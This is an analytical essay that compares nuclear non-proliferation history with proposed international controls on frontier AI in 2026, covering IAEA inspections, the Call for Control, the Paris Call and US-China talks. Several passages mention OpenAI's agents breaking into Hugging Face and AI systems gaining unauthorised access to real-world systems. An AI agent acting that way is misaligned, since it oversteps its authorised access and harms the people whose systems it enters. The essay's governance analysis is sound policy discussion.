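The five recognised nuclear powers have only partly kept their side of the bargain. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but all five still have nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

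### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal.

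The agency's board reported the case to the Security Council, and the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. Instead, it made a deal with North Korea in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The board referred the case again, but the Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the first nuclear test, in October 2006.

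The inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before that test. Their warning made possible the 1994 freeze, which held back plutonium production for eight years. But China would not risk North Korea collapsing, and nobody wanted a war within artillery range of Seoul. North Korea has tested five more bombs since that first test.

### Iran

Iran's case first reached the Security Council in 2006, after it failed to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. As the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its activities and, when Iran did not comply, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. The council suspended those sanctions under a 2015 deal that capped enrichment and gave inspectors much wider access. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly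 confirmed that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then gradually broke the limits, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined later that month. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

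The board again found Iran in breach in June 2026. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report the country to the Security Council, with China, Russia and Niger opposed. The Arms Control Association expects no action there because China and Russia can veto it.

At the November board meeting, Director General Grossi said that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, and Iran still has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to safeguards once conditions allowed (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't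 proceed*).

Iran was still a member of the treaty in late November. But the head of a parliamentary committee said that several bills to leave it were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

Military force destroyed much of Iran's known ability to enrich uranium, but it also left the International Atomic Energy Agency without its knowledge of the material. Other governments may conclude that telling inspectors where their plants are gives future attackers a list of targets.

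### Why better inspectors are not enough

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what happens after a report. Suppose inspectors catch a violation with probability *p*, and other states then punish it with probability *q*. The cheat gains *G* if nobody punishes it and loses *L* if somebody does. Cheating fails to pay, on average, only if

*L* / *G* > (1 − *pq*) / *pq*

If inspectors catch 90% of violations but other states punish only one in five of those, a violation has an 18% chance of being punished (*pq* = 0.18). To deter it, the loss from punishment must be more than 4.6 times the gain the violator hoped for. Perfect inspection would lower that multiple only to 4, while punishing two in five detected violations would lower it to 1.8 without better inspection.

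In an AI agreement, *q* would be lowest for the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because both have a veto in the Security Council. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed its own work. American and Russian arms treaties relied on the same threat, but it was carried out slowly. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but did not withdraw until 2019.

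Resuming the race is a weak penalty if the cheating state already has a decisive lead, so inspectors would have to detect a violation while the other side could still catch up. Aguirre proposes chips that need regular permission to keep running, which would give an agency a faster remedy than the IAEA has ever had. But China would be unlikely to install them if it thought Washington could switch them off.

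### What each side could gain from an AI agreement

Unlike the NPT, which restrained states without nuclear weapons, an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries already leading in AI. It would need a deal between the United States and China, and a separate one to bring in all other countries.

Countries without frontier laboratories could gain some protection from accidents they did not cause, help with testing models, and a say in the rules. They could also gain guaranteed access to the best systems, as NPT members did to reactor technology. Companies now sell most of these systems to almost anyone, and some developers give their models away, so a promise of access is a weaker incentive than it was in 1968. It would be a stronger one if laboratories held back their most capable models, as Anthropic has begun to do. In return, these countries would have to keep unmonitored clusters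 off their territory. Most would give up little by doing so, but a state that hopes to earn money from huge data centres would give up more.

The United States would give up some of its lead and a great deal of possible revenue. China would have to admit foreign inspectors and accept limits on catching up. The two would also want different rules, in a milder form of the quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko. China has reason to prefer a fixed cap slightly above today's best American model, because it could draw level before both countries had to stop. The United States has reason to prefer freezing development in both countries where it stands, which would preserve the American lead.

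Both would also care who controlled the international body. Under a plan like Acheson and Lilienthal's, the body would own the only laboratory allowed to train frontier models. Any other large training run would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. But governments would have to buy out or shut down some of the world's most valuable businesses, and whoever controlled the laboratory's board would control the most powerful AI.

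An inspectorate owned by its member states, like the IAEA, would be less dangerous but also weaker. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget but accepts only voluntary safeguards on its own civilian plants. An AI agency would spend most of its time inspecting its two largest contributors, and either could cripple it by withholding money.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

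In September 2026 a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries asked for the beginnings of such a body. The President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
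2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The Finnish list has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories could still do a lot at home, and the European Commission can already restrict a model in one of the world's largest markets. But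 they could not send an inspector into an American or Chinese laboratory, and the call does not specify what should happen to a state that breaks the rules.

The following day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, while Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

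On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call. It attracted France, Japan and the United Kingdom, three important governments that had stayed out of the September text. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

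The companies promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to work on common evaluation methods and faster warnings of incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration is cautiously worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. It contains no shared limit on risk and no penalty, and it drops September's idea of a new institution. Its most useful part may be the plan to publish test results in a standard format, because inspectors from different countries will need comparable methods before they can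 check compliance with a common rule.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI three times in 2026. The table separates what their governments put in writing from what officials only said.

| Meeting | In writing | In remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed on AI | Talk of guardrails |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits; a channel for reporting AI incidents | Xi urged human control of AI; Trump resisted curbs |
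| Shenzhen, November | A plan to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general | Humans should take part in all military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent |

The May talks ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House version refers to "super intelligence" and a next exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council's version refers to AI and an exchange in November. The two are otherwise similar enough that each government can quote the other's words back to it. Neither version limits what laboratories may build or allows anyone to inspect them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the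 summit.

The result of the November meeting is less clear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement in a television interview after returning from Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the official Chinese account, including the plan for overall relations. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi risks little by taking this position as long as Washington refuses to test it with a concrete offer.

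The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline doesn't limit weapons, but it can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick and believable explanation could keep China from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack.

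### A treaty first or national rules first

MIRI wants an international treaty as soon as possible, and Lifland thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. They argue that a national limit restrains one side and leaves the danger in place. The nuclear record suggests that drafting a treaty need not take long. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, after five years of failed talks. This was possible because they left out underground tests, which were still in dispute.

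Signing a treaty without a way to check it can be worse than waiting. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Work on AI self-improvement also goes on inside ordinary-looking buildings, so a state could sign a ban and secretly break it.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, argues for starting with national rules. August, who audits AI systems for a living, believes a pause probably won't happen because no company or country can risk stopping first. August instead wants countries to register frontier models before deployment, set legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and require independent audits that cover test environments as well as finished products. None of these measures requires a company to slow down. The Future of Life Institute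 wants national governments to go further, with licences, criminal liability for executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and exclusion from the market for companies that don't comply.

The nuclear test pause of 1958 is some evidence against the claim that nobody can stop first. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended tests that year without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and, a month later, set off the largest bomb ever exploded. An informal pause is therefore possible, but a government that relies on one needs to be ready for a rival that has spent the time preparing to restart.

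The nuclear record supports August's view that national control should come before an international agreement. The IAEA checks each state's own accounts of its nuclear material, so inspectors have little to verify in a country without a national accounting system. The United States put its nuclear industry under government control in 1946, more than twenty years before the NPT. AI companies are private, so a government that signed a treaty today could not be sure of keeping its promises. It would first need a law that let it see what its laboratories were doing and order them to stop.

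Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Chemical companies helped negotiators design the checks for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and American manufacturers urged the Senate to approve it in 1997, partly because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out. But these companies accepted inspections to show that they were not making chemical weapons, which they had no wish to sell, whereas AI laboratories would be accepting limits on their main business.

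### Export controls and a coalition of democracies

Amodei proposes that democratic countries first agree among themselves and then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Export controls on chips are meant to keep China behind in the meantime and give it a reason to bargain.

Nuclear exporters formed a similar group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The controls slowed several weapons programmes but did not stop the most determined ones. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, bought parts through front companies, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

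The Soviet Union belonged to the exporters' group from the start. It and the United States, the two main rivals, were jointly keeping dangerous equipment from everyone else, whereas today's American chip controls are aimed at the other main rival, China. The controls may give Washington leverage, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, over which Washington would have none. The new American licensing rule for remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

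Chips also earn their makers far more than centrifuge parts did. Chip controls cut companies off from customers in one of the world's largest economies, which gives them a strong reason to lobby for exceptions.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect others to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It doesn't require inspectors or the Security Council, and each state can carry out the threat alone.

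Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an obvious attack, while a state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, using intelligence about work inside a laboratory. Neither side knows exactly what would provoke the other. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might bomb a data centre that was serving hospitals and banks.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to a larger secret programme that inspectors missed for a decade. Israel also bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before. None of these three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its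 first test in 1964 but decided against it. China can now retaliate with nuclear missiles.

An AI programme would be harder to destroy than any of these programmes. A state can copy a model's weights to a dozen places before an attack, and its researchers can continue on other chips. Sabotage could still interrupt a large training run, so the threat of it might discourage states from openly racing to build superintelligence. But it would also make governments hide and scatter their data centres, when a treaty would require them to declare and concentrate them.

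### The case against limits

Opponents of limits fear that China would keep working while America stopped. Their best evidence is that the Soviet Union continued its germ-weapons programme after the United States ended its own offensive programme in 1969. This is a strong objection to a one-sided pause or an unverified promise, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both sides can check, because that would slow China too. But the technical checks may not be widespread until sometime between 2028 and 2034, so opponents have a good argument for the next few years, which may be the most important ones.

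The money at stake makes the objection more persuasive to governments. A country that gave up its lead in AI might lose its most valuable companies and much of its expected growth and military advantage, whereas one that gave up uranium enrichment could buy reactor fuel abroad and lose little. This makes *G* larger in the inequality above, so the penalty for cheating would have to be larger too.

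Other critics worry more about abuse of power than about China. Officials with the authority to stop anyone from building advanced AI could use it against political opponents or to protect favoured companies. The NPT is a cautionary precedent because it made a permanent exception for the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967. An AI treaty that let existing laboratories continue but stopped newcomers would create a similar exception.

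The IAEA has never become an overbearing power. It cannot enter a building without the host country's consent, as its experience in Iran shows. Concentrated power is a much greater danger with a body that owns the technology than with one that only inspects it. Without limits on AI, power could also become concentrated in whichever company or government reached superintelligence first.

### Decades of diplomacy and the pace of AI

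International bodies can move quickly when the major powers agree and trained staff already exist. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Within a month, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, although Syria had concealed part of its programme. The chemical weapons inspectorate had been working for 16 years by 2013, and no such inspectorate exists for AI.

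Even quick diplomacy is slow compared with AI progress. Negotiators needed 20 months to get from the interim deal with Iran to the full one in July 2015. If AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow almost fiftyfold in that time, so a treaty with fixed technical limits could be out of date by the time it is signed. Negotiators would do better to agree on the institution and its right of access, then let its staff update the limits. But a state that accepted this would be agreeing to rules it had not seen, which governments rarely do on matters of security.

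Many of the main advances in nuclear control followed a shock. The hotline and the test ban came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. The attack on Hugging Face has already had some of this effect, since the Call for Control refers to AI systems that gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A worse accident might persuade the United States and China to accept inspections. It might also convince each that the other was about to win, as the Soviet test of 1949 helped persuade President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Some supporters of a treaty fear that the first serious AI disaster would be so large that there would be no chance to learn from it.

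A crisis is most likely to produce an agreement when officials have already done the preparatory work. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for more than two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report such accidents promptly, and it took effect a month later. They agreed so quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. The Paris Call's signatories have promised to work on incident categories, which could be equally useful if they finish them before a crisis.
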